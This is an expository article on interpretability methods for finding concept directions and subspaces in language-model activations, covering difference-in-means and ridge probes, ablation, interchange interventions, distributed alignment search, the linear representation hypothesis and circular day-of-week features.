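# Comparing concept directions with subspaces in neural networks

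## How concepts are located in a network's activations

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each passing a long list of numbers to the next. Interpretability researchers try to work out what those numbers represent. They often find that a human concept, such as the sentiment of a film review or the truth of a sentence, corresponds to a direction in the space of all possible lists. Once researchers know the direction, they can detect the concept in the network with simple arithmetic, and can sometimes change the network's behavior by shifting the numbers in that direction.

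Researchers disagree about how well a single direction describes a concept. Some think one direction per concept is a good description. Others think many concepts take up several directions, which together span a subspace. Still others think the evidence doesn't show that any particular direction or subspace is the right one. Much of the disagreement involves comparing vectors. Two methods usually return different vectors for the same concept in the same network, and judging whether the difference is meaningful requires some knowledge of how each method works.

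A convenient running example is a person's birth year in Llama-2-7B, an open-weight language model that Meta released in 2023. Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, took people and their birth years from the public database Wikidata. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, turned that data into a compact test. They use only people born between 1900 and 1999 and prompt the model with a name followed by "was born in 19", so the next character should be the digit of the decade. For Karl Popper, born in 1902, it should be 0.

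### Activations, directions and subspaces

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes one activation for each token at each layer. In Llama-2-7B, an activation h is a list of d = 4,096 numbers, which can be read as the coordinates of a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. Emneby and colleagues take the activation on the last token of the name, at layer 8 of 32, because interventions had the most effect there. Their 8,000 prompts give a cloud of 8,000 points. If the model represents birth year, the points for people born late should be separated from the points for people born early in some consistent way. If the model also uses birth year, the later layers' outputs should depend on where a point lies.

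A direction is a vector v in this space, usually scaled to length 1 because only its orientation matters. The product vᵀh, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results, is then the coordinate of h along v, or how far h lies in that direction. Most papers compare two directions u and v using cosine similarity, uᵀv / (|u||v|), which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

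A subspace is the set of all combinations c₁u₁ + … + cₖuₖ of some vectors u₁ to uₖ. If none of these vectors is a combination of the others, the subspace has rank k. A line through the origin has rank 1, and a plane through the origin has rank 2. It helps to choose an orthonormal basis, in which the vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. These vectors form the columns of a matrix U with d rows and k columns. Uᵀh then gives the k coordinates of h inside the subspace. Multiplying these coordinates by U gives UUᵀh, the projection of h, which is the point in the subspace nearest to h. The remainder, h − UUᵀh, is at right angles to every vector in the subspace.

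A subspace of rank 2 or more has infinitely many orthonormal bases but only one projection matrix. For example, u₁ = (1, 0, 0) and u₂ = (0, 1, 0) span a plane, and the point (2, 3, 5) projects onto it at (2, 3, 0). The vectors (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 span the same plane and give the same projection, although their cosine similarities with u₁ and u₂ are all about 0.71 or −0.71. In general, if the k columns of U are an orthonormal basis and Q is any k × k rotation, the columns of UQ are an orthonormal basis for the same subspace, and UQ(UQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀUᵀ = UUᵀ. Comparing the first column of one basis with the first column of another therefore compares two arbitrary choices. At rank 1, the only unit basis vectors are v and −v.

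Usage in the literature is looser than this. Heinzerling and Inui, for instance, call any low-dimensional subspace a "direction."

### Finding a direction from labelled examples

The simplest recipe is the difference in means. Average the activations on inputs that have the concept, average those on inputs that lack it, and subtract:

v = mean of h with the concept − mean of h without it

Birth year is a number, so it has to be split into two groups, say at 1950. The vector then runs from the mean activation for the earlier births to the mean for the later ones. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) applies the same method to positive and negative adjectives in film reviews. The method is still in use. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, describes how Tagliabue and colleagues used it to build a "pain" direction and how Sofroniew and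 colleagues used it to build directions for emotions. The direction depends on the comparison set. The pain direction is the mean over sentences about pain minus the mean over control sentences, and because the controls include fear and negative emotion, the subtraction pushes the result away from those two.

Cutting the scale at 1950 also throws information away, since 1951 and 1999 end up in the same group. A regression probe keeps the numbers. A least-squares probe looks for weights w and a constant b that minimise

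Σⱼ (wᵀhⱼ + b − fⱼ)²

where fⱼ is the birth year of person j, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one. The concept direction is w divided by its length. A ridge probe minimises the same sum plus a penalty λ|w|², which discourages large weights. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, used ridge probes to predict places and dates from Llama-2 activations. In matrix form, with one row of A per person and both A and the targets F centred on their means, the solution is

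w = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀF

Setting λ to zero gives least squares again. Gurnee and Tegmark choose the λ that predicts best on examples left out of the fit, while Emneby and colleagues choose the value that gives the most effective direction for interventions.

The penalty does more than shrink w: it turns it. Take as axes the principal components of the activations, which are perpendicular directions in order of decreasing variance. Emneby and colleagues show that the probe's weight on component i is

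wᵢ = cᵢ / (sᵢ² + λ/n)

where cᵢ is the covariance between birth year and the coordinate along that component, sᵢ² is the variance of the coordinate, and n is the number of examples. Least squares divides by the variance alone, so a component along which activations hardly move can still receive a large weight. When λ is very large, the denominators become nearly equal and w points along the covariances themselves. For a yes-or-no label, the vector of covariances is the difference in means up to a scale factor. Least squares and the difference in means thus sit at opposite ends of one family, with ridge probes in between, and the recipes can be expected to disagree wherever some directions vary much more than others.

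For a yes-or-no concept, most researchers fit a logistic probe instead. It gives the probability that an input has the concept as 1 / (1 + exp(−(wᵀh + b))), and training adjusts w to give each labelled example's own label a high probability. The concept direction is again w divided by its length. This direction is perpendicular to the boundary that best separates the two groups, and it need not be parallel to the line between their centres.

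The first principal component, the direction along which the activations vary most, can also serve as a concept direction, and finding it requires no labels. This works when a researcher has built the inputs so that mainly the concept varies, as with template film reviews that differ mostly in their sentiment words. In the birth-year data, the inputs are real people's names, which differ in many ways besides birth year. The ridge direction that performs best under intervention there has little overlap with the first component, although the variance along that component is about 6,700 times larger than the variance along the ridge direction.

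Researchers also choose which labels to fit directions to. Heinzerling and Inui use the year that the model outputs when prompted, and fit their directions with partial least squares, a regression method that looks for directions that covary strongly with a target. Emneby and colleagues fit to the true year. The two years mostly agree for famous people, but for obscure people a direction fitted to the true year could differ from one fitted to the model's answer.

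### Finding a subspace

Several of these methods extend to more than one direction. A logistic probe that treats the ten decades as ten classes has one weight vector for each class, and the span of the ten vectors is a candidate subspace for birth decade. Another method averages the activations for each decade and takes the principal components of the ten averages, which span at most nine dimensions once centred. Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater (2026), in *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models*, compare both methods with several others on models of text and speech. For every method except LEACE, they put the vectors into a matrix Y, compute its singular value decomposition Y = UΣVᵀ, and use UUᵀ as the projection. LEACE, which was designed for erasure, first rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, which usually makes its projection onto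 the subspace oblique rather than orthogonal.

Repeated probing builds a subspace one direction at a time:

1. Fit a probe for the concept and scale its weight vector to length 1, giving v₁.
2. Remove that direction from every activation, replacing h with h − v₁v₁ᵀh.
3. Fit a new probe on what is left, giving v₂, remove that as well, and continue.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than guessing.

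Ravfogel and colleagues published this procedure, called iterative nullspace projection, in 2020. The directions it collects span the concept subspace, and the number of directions is the subspace's rank. The rank depends partly on the stopping rule, which sets how close to guessing a classifier's accuracy must be before the procedure ends.

A later method finds all the directions at once. A classifier is trained to predict an attribute from activations with k directions removed, while a second optimisation chooses those directions to make the classifier fail. The researcher fixes k in advance. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses this method in a benchmark that tests how well methods separate the attributes of an entity inside Llama-2-7B. The benchmark includes five attributes of 928 Nobel laureates, one of which is birth year.

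### Intervening on activations

All the methods so far look at activations without touching them. An intervention changes an activation partway through the computation, lets the remaining layers run, and records what comes out. Steering adds a multiple of a direction:

h → h + αv

Heinzerling and Inui did this with Llama-2-13B, which correctly gives Karl Popper's birth year as 1902. When they pushed the activations along one of their birth-year directions, the answer changed to 1929, then 1957, then 1968 as α grew, and reached 2012 near the top of the range. The formula does not keep the answers plausible. Along a population direction, the model's answer for the German town of Zittau went from 40,000 to 7.5 billion. Their edits also covered five layers and up to four tokens at once, so they changed more activations than a single addition at one point would.

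Ablation removes a direction:

h → h − vvᵀh

Projecting a direction v out of an activation h sets the coordinate along v to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For a subspace with orthonormal basis U, the formula is h − UUᵀh. If the model can then no longer identify the decade, the removed part contained something it needs. If its behavior doesn't change, it may never have used v, or it may have the same information in other directions. Some of the damage may also come from the zero itself. If every name in the data has a coordinate between 4 and 9 along v, for example, zero is a value the later layers never normally receive. Many researchers therefore insert the average value instead.

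An interchange intervention avoids invented values by borrowing them from a second input. The base is the input whose output one watches, and the source supplies the replacement:

h_base → h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The edited activation has the source's coordinates inside the subspace and the base's coordinates outside it. For a single direction v, the edit adds (vᵀh_source − vᵀh_base)v to the base activation. For example, the base might be a person born in the 1920s, with coordinate −1.2 along v, and the source a person born in the 1980s, with coordinate 2.0. The intervention then adds 3.2v at layer 8, and the model finishes its computation on the base prompt. If v encodes birth year, the predicted digit should move from 2 towards 8. Emneby and colleagues measure this movement with the expected decade, the average of the digits 0 to 9 weighted by the probability that the model assigns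 to each. The model did produce the swapped coordinate for the source person, but it may never produce the mixture of two people's activations without intervention.

The rank of U strongly affects what a successful swap shows. If U spans all 4,096 dimensions, the swap replaces the whole activation with the source's, so we should expect the output to follow the source. In Llama-2-7B, Huang and colleagues found that as the swap included more dimensions, methods generally became better at changing the intended attribute but worse at leaving the others unchanged.

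### Distributed alignment search

Each intervention above needs a direction or subspace to start from. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead uses the interventions to find the subspace. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method.

1. **Write down a causal hypothesis.** This is a small program with a named intermediate variable that is supposed to mirror the network. For birth year it could hardly be simpler: the name determines a birth decade, and the birth decade determines the digit.

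2. **Collect pairs of base and source inputs, and label each with the output that the hypothesis predicts after a swap.** To get the label, run the program on the base, but set the intermediate variable to the value it has for the source. For birth year the label is just the decade of the source. In other tasks it can be an answer that neither input would give. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, use addition with a "carry the one" variable. The base is 17 + 25, where the units digits produce a carry, and the source is 30 + 47, where they do not. A swap of the carry variable should turn the base's answer from 42 into 32. They keep only inputs that the model answers correctly, on the ground that the hypothesis is meant to explain success.

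3. **Choose where to intervene and how many dimensions to swap.** For the running example this means layer 8, the last token of the name, and k = 1. Start with a random orthonormal basis U and freeze all of the network's own weights.

4. **Run the swap.** Record h_source, run the base up to layer 8, apply the interchange formula with the current U, and let the remaining layers produce an output.

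5. **Compute the loss.** Geiger and colleagues use cross-entropy, which is small when the network assigns high probability to the predicted answer. Emneby and colleagues, with a numerical target, use the squared difference between the expected decade and the decade of the source.

6. **Update U by gradient descent.** The gradient runs back through the frozen layers to the entries of U, and the update keeps the columns orthonormal. Then repeat from step 4 with new pairs.

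The published versions differ in some details. The original method learns a full rotation of activation space and swaps the first k rotated coordinates. At 4,096 dimensions, the rotation matrix has about 16.8 million entries, so Huang and colleagues learn only the k vectors they need. *ReFT* (2024) writes the same swap as b + Rᵀ(Rs − Rb), where b is the base, s is the source and the rows of R are the basis vectors, so R is the Uᵀ used above. DAS requires choosing k in advance, but *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a variant, Boundless DAS, that learns k along with the rotation.

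The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of base and source pairs for which the network's output after the swap matches the hypothesis's prediction. On a small network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation, Geiger and colleagues reached 100%, while a search over groups of individual neurons reached at most 60%. Scores on larger models have been lower. For the carry variable, Mueller and colleagues report that DAS scored 65% at the best layer of Llama-3.1 8B and 35% in Gemma-2 2B, a small Google model. DAS was the best method overall in their comparison, but on Gemma-2 a method that selects among principal components scored higher, at 44%.

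Such percentages need a baseline. If the ten birth decades were equally common, a swap that had no effect would still score about 10% for a model that always answers correctly, because the base and source would share a decade that often. The birth-year hypothesis also has a weakness, because its prediction is simply the source's answer, which swapping the entire activation could also produce. Huang and colleagues therefore also require the other attributes to stay the same. Swapping the birth-year subspace between two laureates should change the year but not the country of birth. Averaged over all the attributes in the benchmark, for entities not used in training, replacing the full activation scored 40.5% on the two requirements together, DAS scored 56.5%, and a version of DAS trained on both requirements scored 60.1%.

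### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A probe's accuracy on examples outside its training set is evidence that it can read a concept from the activations at a given location. Gurnee and Tegmark predicted the year of death of historical figures from Llama-2-7B activations and accounted for 78.5% of its variance. They note that such a result does not imply that the model uses the information. It may not even tell us much about the model. Barenholtz ran the same kind of probe on fixed vectors, one for each Wikipedia article, derived from the words and links around mentions of the article's subject. No network processes the name. For the figures who have such a vector, the fixed vectors accounted for 80% of the variance in year of death, compared with 82% for Llama-2-7B. However, the fixed vectors have the advantage that somebody has already settled which person a name refers to.

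Only an intervention can show whether changing part of an activation alters the output. A probe can succeed even where such a change has little or no effect. The least-squares direction for birth year, for example, predicts the year on its own training data better than the other directions do, but moving the activation along it barely changes the model's answer. For this reason, Heinzerling and Inui treat their regressions as correlational evidence and use steering to support a causal claim.

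A change in the output is necessary but not sufficient to show that the network itself uses a direction or subspace for a concept, partly because the change may not be specific to that concept. In Llama-2-7B, Heinzerling and Inui found an average rank correlation of 0.65 between the size of a push and the value the model then stated for the targeted property, compared with 0.53 for properties they were not targeting. Some of this spillover is legitimate, since a person born later will usually die later. They also suggest that this model may keep several quantities in a shared "small to large" subspace, in which case "birth-year direction" would be the wrong name.

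The other difficulty is that an edit can produce behaviour that the network would not have produced on its own. *ReFT* replaces the source coordinates in the interchange formula with values learned from training data, which makes it an efficient way to fine-tune a model for new tasks. A method flexible enough to teach a model something new can also find a subspace where edits produce the behaviour a causal hypothesis predicts, even if the unedited network does not work that way. Geiger and colleagues checked for this by running DAS on networks with random weights. Accuracy stayed at chance in small networks but rose above it when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude wider than the input.

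## The case for one direction per concept

Most of the methods above can return a single vector for a concept. One simple explanation for why those vectors work is that the network itself represents the concept as one direction, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, in which every feature a network uses is a direction, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples, such as models that place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version is hard to refute because finding a concept without a single direction doesn't contradict it.

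The view that each concept has one direction is most plausible for yes-or-no concepts, when the model, layer and inputs are specified. Even then, the result can depend heavily on which concept the researcher tests. Lee and colleagues describe a model trained on the board game Othello, where linear probes could tell black pieces from white ones only 62–75% of the time. Probes for "my piece" and "your piece" reached 99%. An apparent failure may therefore only mean that the researcher tested the wrong concept, although allowing this explanation also makes the view harder to test.

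### A definition for yes-or-no concepts

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) noticed that researchers used "linear representation" for three claims. The first is that word pairs such as "king" and "queen" all differ by the same vector, the second is that a linear probe can read the concept, and the third is that adding a vector changes the concept without changing others. Park and colleagues give a definition that connects these claims.

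They work at the last step of a language model. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector λ(x), and it holds a fixed vector γ(y) for every word y that could come next. The probability of y is proportional to exp(λ(x)ᵀγ(y)). A concept W is anything that can change in the output while everything else stays the same, so a list of word pairs can specify it. For male⇒female, the list includes ("king", "queen") and ("man", "woman"). The concept has a linear representation if one vector γ_W satisfies

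γ("queen") − γ("king") = αγ_W, with α > 0

and likewise for every other pair. The size α may differ between pairs, but the direction may not.

A rule for reading the concept follows almost immediately. When we divide the probability of "queen" by that of "king", the normalizing constant cancels, which leaves

log [P("queen") / P("king")] = λ(x)ᵀ(γ("queen") − γ("king")) = αλ(x)ᵀγ_W

The log-odds are therefore linear in λ(x), and γ_W supplies the probe's weights.

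Changing the concept requires a second vector, λ_W. Park and colleagues define it using pairs of contexts that shift the target concept but no concept that can vary independently of it, such as "He is the monarch of England" and "She is the monarch of England". They show that λ_Wᵀγ_W is positive and that λ_Wᵀγ_Z is zero for any such independent concept Z. Adding cλ_W to λ(x) therefore raises the log-odds of "queen" over "king" by cαλ_Wᵀγ_W and leaves the log-odds of "King" over "king" unchanged. Even when the hypothesis holds exactly, the vector for reading the concept and the vector for changing it need not be parallel. They coincide only under a particular way of measuring angles, the causal inner product.

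Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts in Llama-2-7B, from verb endings to translation between French and Spanish. For each concept, they averaged the differences between paired words' vectors, leaving out one pair, and checked whether that pair's difference pointed the same way. For every concept except thing⇒part, the pairs lined up much better than random pairs of words did. When they added the male⇒female vector after "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" eventually fell out of the top five.

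The definition is narrower than people who cite it sometimes assume. Its proofs cover only the last layer, while Lee and colleagues find the clearest evidence for linear directions in middle layers, and nobody has explained the mismatch. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, add that no single pair of words expresses truthfulness, and that "king" and "queen" differ in their first letter and their rank in a pack of cards as well as in gender. They use contrasting prompts instead of word pairs. They scale each difference in activations to length 1 and assume that the results scatter around one true direction. The best estimate of that direction is then the sum of the scaled differences, which is closely related to the difference in means.

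### Why one direction could be enough

A linear probe for a yes-or-no concept has one weight vector, and erasing the concept also requires removing only one direction. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if the classes have the same mean activation. Two means differ by a single vector, so projecting out that vector removes everything a linear classifier could use on that data. Repeated probing can take many rounds because each round removes the probe's weight vector, which usually leaves the class means different. A concept with more values, such as birth decade, can also have one direction per concept if we treat it as several yes-or-no concepts, a conversion that *AxBench* (2025) mentions.

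However, the theorem holds for any two groups of activations, even groups assigned at random, and it covers only linear classifiers. *MANCE* (2026) notes that after this kind of erasure, a non-linear probe can still recover a concept from differences in how the two groups vary around their shared mean. To connect the theorem to networks, defenders usually cite a 2022 argument by Elhage and colleagues. A typical layer begins with a linear map, so a neuron in the next layer can pick out a concept in one step if the concept lies along a direction.

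Another argument concerns room. A language model presumably needs many more concepts than it has dimensions. Only d vectors can be exactly perpendicular in d dimensions, but far more can be nearly perpendicular. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write the activation as h = z₁a₁ + … + zₘaₘ, where zⱼ is the strength of concept j and aⱼ is its vector. A probe bᵢ for concept i then returns

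bᵢᵀh = Σⱼ zⱼbᵢᵀaⱼ

Every term with j ≠ i is interference. If at most k concepts are present at once, with strengths between −1 and 1, and every unwanted product bᵢᵀaⱼ is smaller than ε/k, the total interference stays below ε. Random vectors can achieve this when d is on the order of k² log m, so the number of concepts m can grow exponentially with d.

Garg and colleagues also point out that the concept vectors themselves can be far from perpendicular, contrary to a common reading of this result. The result requires each concept's probe to be nearly perpendicular to the other concepts' vectors. For example, let a_cat = (1, 0) and a_happy = (0.6, 0.8), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. The probes b_cat = (1, −0.75) and b_happy = (0, 1.25) still read both concepts without error. The cosine similarity between a_cat and its own probe is only 0.8.

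The case for one direction per concept would be stronger if the directions were unique. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) gives conditions under which they are. Suppose that at most K concepts describe any input and that the inputs cover every combination of concepts. Then any other set of directions either needs at least 2K directions for some input or is worse than some alternative on both the total number of directions and the number needed per input. Real text may not contain every combination, so it is unclear how far the theorem applies to language models.

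The practical argument for single vectors is that they are cheap to compute. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write 1,000 stories for each side of 1,036 contrasts, such as honest goal pursuit against gaming the reward, at a cost of about $0.48 per contrast. They computed one difference in means for each contrast and tested how well it sorted new stories, using AUROC, the probability that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it (0.5 is chance). With 8 stories per side, the median AUROC was already 0.81–0.93, but vectors from separate sets of 8 stories had a cosine similarity of only 0.39–0.47. The similarity rose to 0.91–0.93 with 128 stories, and was above 0.99 between two halves of the full set.

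We should expect the rise in similarity from 8 to 128 stories if the estimates differ only because of sampling noise. Noise variance falls in proportion to the number of stories, so a similarity of 0.39–0.47 at 8 stories implies 0.91–0.93 at 128. But averages converge for any two sets of texts. The agreement shows that the difference in means is well defined, but we would see the same agreement if the concept also occupied five other directions. The steering results are better evidence that the vectors matter. Another language model judged whether the output expressed the concept, answered the prompt and read fluently. At the best settings for each of three models, the average score was 1.18–1.27 out of 2.

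### A reasoning bias explained with two directions

Single directions can also help explain a model's mistakes. An argument is logically valid if its conclusion follows from its premises, whether or not the conclusion is true. "All canines are cats; all canines are dogs; therefore some dogs are cats" is valid. People and language models both tend to misjudge such arguments. In *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025) gave 1,280 three-line arguments like this one to ten models from the Qwen-2.5, Qwen-3 and Gemma-3 families. Without step-by-step reasoning, Qwen2.5-32B correctly judged 100% of the valid arguments with true conclusions but 61% of those with false ones. It correctly judged 98% of the invalid arguments with false conclusions but 68% of those with true ones. The average of the two gaps, which the paper calls the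 content effect, is 0.348.

They then computed one difference-in-means vector for validity, from arguments grouped by the model's own answers, and another for plausibility, from separate statements that the model called true or false. In late layers, adding or subtracting either vector flipped nearly all of the model's answers on the corresponding task. Across their two main models, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.48–0.64, while control vectors for harmlessness and for broader versus narrower terms had similarities to the validity vector between −0.17 and 0.13. Over 57 combinations of model and prompt, an increase of 0.1 in similarity was associated with an increase of about 0.056 in the content effect (p = 0.017).

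The correlation may be partly an artifact of the labels. The accuracies above imply that around two-thirds of the arguments Qwen2.5-32B called valid had true conclusions, compared with fewer than four in ten of those it called invalid. The validity vector will therefore partly reflect plausibility, and more strongly in more biased models, even if the network represents the two concepts separately.

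This problem affects the steering evidence less, because the plausibility vector comes from statements with no argument attached. In nine of the ten models, steering one task with the other task's vector flipped more than 75% of answers at one or more layers. However, "true" and "valid" are both affirmative answers, and the controls don't rule out a shared direction for approval. Overlap between the vectors also can't fully explain the content effect, because step-by-step reasoning cut the effect in Qwen2.5-32B to 0.096 but did not significantly change the similarity between the vectors across the ten models.

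Bertolazzi and colleagues also reduced the bias directly by adding a vector at layer 43 of Qwen2.5-32B. The vector was the average activation on the validity task minus the average on the plausibility task, multiplied by 1.5. The content effect fell to 0.072, and accuracy rose from 81.6% to 82.2%. But the vector separates two tasks, so this result is weak evidence about whether validity itself has one direction.

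### Does a second direction make concreteness harder to read?

Ghosh and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Concreteness Through a Figurative Lens*, make the stronger claim that models compress a concept into one direction. They studied concreteness, which separates the window in "the window was broken" from the one in "a window of opportunity." They took Wikipedia sentences containing nouns that people had rated as very concrete or very abstract, asked four models how concrete each noun was, and computed a difference in means at every layer. They then stacked the vectors from all the layers and used singular value decomposition to find their main shared direction. On 500 pairs of sentences that used the same noun literally and figuratively, this one direction reached an AUROC of about 0.90 from the middle layers onward.

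The AUROC fell when Ghosh and Jiang used two, three or four directions, which they take as further evidence that concreteness lies along a single direction. But the drop is suspicious, because a classifier with two coordinates can always give the second a weight of zero. The best such classifier therefore can't do worse on its training data than one with a single coordinate. It could do worse on new data by overfitting, but even three extra weights are unlikely to cause much of it.

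The drop comes from the scoring. Ghosh and Jiang did not fit a classifier to the coordinates. They averaged them, and the average of k coordinates is

(u₁ᵀh + … + uₖᵀh) / k = ((u₁ + … + uₖ) / k)ᵀh

This is again a projection onto one direction. With k = 2, the test replaces u₁ with a vector 45 degrees away from it, and with k = 4 the angle is 60 degrees. The choice between u₁ + u₂ and u₁ − u₂ is arbitrary, since singular vectors have no natural sign. The experiment shows that u₁ is a better direction than these mixtures, but it doesn't test whether a second dimension carries information about concreteness. The method was also unlikely to find such a dimension, because it starts with only one vector per layer.

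In a more informative comparison, a classifier trained on full activations beat the single direction on all six datasets of figurative language. The margin was small on five (on one set of idioms, the direction's AUROC was 95.2% and the classifier's was 98.5%) and large on the sixth, a set of metonyms (85.7% and 96.3%). The classifier was also non-linear and had seen examples from each dataset, so extra dimensions may not explain the gap. One direction clearly captures most of the information about figurative use available in these models' activations. It works less well for steering, which turned 9–15 of 100 literal sentences figurative, compared with none without steering, and raised the number of figurative sentences rewritten literally from 39–52 to 67–75.

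### What the view predicts

If a concept has one direction, independent estimates of that direction should agree as closely as noise allows. A fair test compares estimates of the same kind, because the vector for reading a concept can differ from the vector for changing it even if the concept has one direction. For English text in one model, *Concept Direction Reliability Across Languages with Different Tokenizer Fertility* (2026) reports agreement of 0.858 between differences in means from separate halves of the data, but only 0.516 between probe weights.

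Noise probably doesn't explain every failure. *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) compares two difference-in-means vectors, built from different data, that are both meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. Their cosine similarity was 0.80 in Gemma-3 12B, 0.26 in Gemma-3 4B and −0.01 in Qwen-3.5 9B. A defender can cite *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) to argue that contrasting examples also differ in other ways, which contaminates the estimate. That could explain the similarity of 0.26, but a similarity of −0.01 would mean that the contamination had far outweighed the concept in at least one of the two vectors.

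The view also predicts that one direction should be enough to control a concept. The best-known apparent success is refusal of harmful requests, which Arditi and colleagues traced to a single direction. Other results are uneven. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) finds that steering moved 29–43% of samples the wrong way, depending on the type of prompt, and worked better where the differences between individual pairs of activations pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) takes low agreement between such differences as a sign that one direction approximates the behavior poorly.

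*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tests how many dimensions an intervention needs to control a model's answer. The prompts give an object one property inside a painting, for example, and another outside it, and the intervention is meant to switch which one the model reports. A single direction learned with DAS succeeded every time in Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, though each result comes from one training run. Qwen2.5-3B needed two to four dimensions for full control. In that model, the difference in means did no better than a random direction, at about 58%.

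## The case for a subspace of several directions

In Qwen2.5-3B, one direction was not enough to switch every answer. This alone is weak evidence that the concept has more than one dimension, because every plane contains infinitely many lines, so a search over planes should do at least as well as a search over lines for any concept. The stronger arguments for subspaces are based on the structure of the concept.

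### Three values on a triangle

Suppose a concept has three values, and the mean activations for those values lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle. Ignoring the coordinates on which they agree, the means might be

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The horizontal direction separates A from B and C but gives B and C the same coordinate. The vertical direction gives all three different coordinates (0, 0.87 and −0.87), so a probe with two thresholds could read the concept from it. Interventions along the vertical direction still fail. If the base has value B and the source has value A, swapping the vertical coordinate produces (−0.5, 0), which is halfway between B and C. Erasure fails too, because removing the vertical direction leaves A at 1 and the other two at −0.5, so a linear probe can still pick out A. Removing any other single direction also leaves some difference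 between the means.

The same reasoning applies to a concept with k values. Subtracting one mean from each of the others gives k − 1 vectors whose span contains every difference between the means. If the means are in general position, these vectors are linearly independent, so the span has dimension k − 1. Because a linear probe can use any remaining difference between the means, erasing the concept requires removing k − 1 directions.

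General position is a strong condition. Without it, k − 1 is only an upper limit on the number of dimensions needed. Ten birth decades could need nine dimensions, but one is enough if their means lie in order along a straight line. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (Huang and Hahn, 2025) gives an example from a toy network trained to compress 40 features into 12 dimensions and reconstruct them. The features came in two groups of 20, with at most one feature per group active at a time. After training, each group occupied only 5 dimensions. Features that never occur together can't interfere with one another, so the network could fit them into fewer dimensions.

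For language models, Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *Geometry of Categorical & Hierarchical Concepts in LLMs*, prove that the vectors for k values form a simplex of k − 1 dimensions (a triangle for three values, a tetrahedron for four) if contexts could give those values any set of probabilities. They also found simplices for categories of animals. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, repeated the analysis with categories of unrelated objects, and with word vectors from an untrained model, and found simplices in both cases. This is expected, because a handful of arbitrary vectors in 2,048 dimensions will almost certainly be in general position, and so form a simplex. We can therefore use a simplex to count the directions that separate the values, but not to determine whether the model treats them as values of one concept.

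### Features that cannot be split up

Someone who believes in one direction per concept can still treat A, B and C as three yes-or-no concepts. To rule this out, we need a concept that doesn't come apart into simpler ones. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, propose a definition. Take the coordinates of a feature inside its subspace, over the inputs on which the feature is active. The feature is reducible if some rotation and shift divides the coordinates into two parts, a and b, that meet either of two conditions:

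- **Separable:** the parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a)p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- **Mixture:** the inputs fall into two groups that don't overlap, and in one of them b is always zero. Breeds of dog might be an example, if each breed has its own direction.

A feature is irreducible if it meets neither condition under any rotation. The triangle is a mixture, because a line through B and C contains all the inputs with those two values. The triangle needs a plane, but by this definition it is not a truly two-dimensional feature.

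Taken literally, the definition would exclude any finite set of points, because some line always passes through two of them. Engels and colleagues therefore use two scores. The first is the smallest mutual information between the two parts over all rotations, which is zero for a separable feature. The second is the largest share of inputs that fit in a narrow band around some line. If all values are equally common, the second score is 2/3 for three points in a triangle and 2/7 for seven points spaced evenly around a circle.

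Seven points on a circle are a natural way to represent the days of the week. If α runs from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, each day lies at

(cos(2πα/7), sin(2πα/7))

The horizontal coordinate is 0.62 for both Tuesday and Sunday, so it doesn't separate them. A tilted direction gives all seven days different values, but it can't preserve their cyclic order, because a line has ends. This matters for arithmetic because moving forward β days on the circle rotates the point by an angle of 2πβ/7 from any starting day. On a line, moving forward one day would be a short step for six of the days and a long jump back for the seventh. Seven days in general position would need six dimensions, while the circle needs only two.

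### Do models use the circles?

Engels and colleagues looked for such features with sparse autoencoders, which learn a large dictionary of vectors and rebuild each activation from a few of them. They grouped dictionary vectors with high cosine similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the resulting shapes. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, those for days, months and years of the twentieth century ranked 9th, 28th and 15th. Days and months formed circles in the right order in both GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components, while the first reflected how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is closer to a cone.

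They then gave models problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B solved 31 of 49 problems about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B solved 29 and 143. GPT-2 solved 8 and 10, about as many as by guessing, so a model can have the circles without being able to do the arithmetic.

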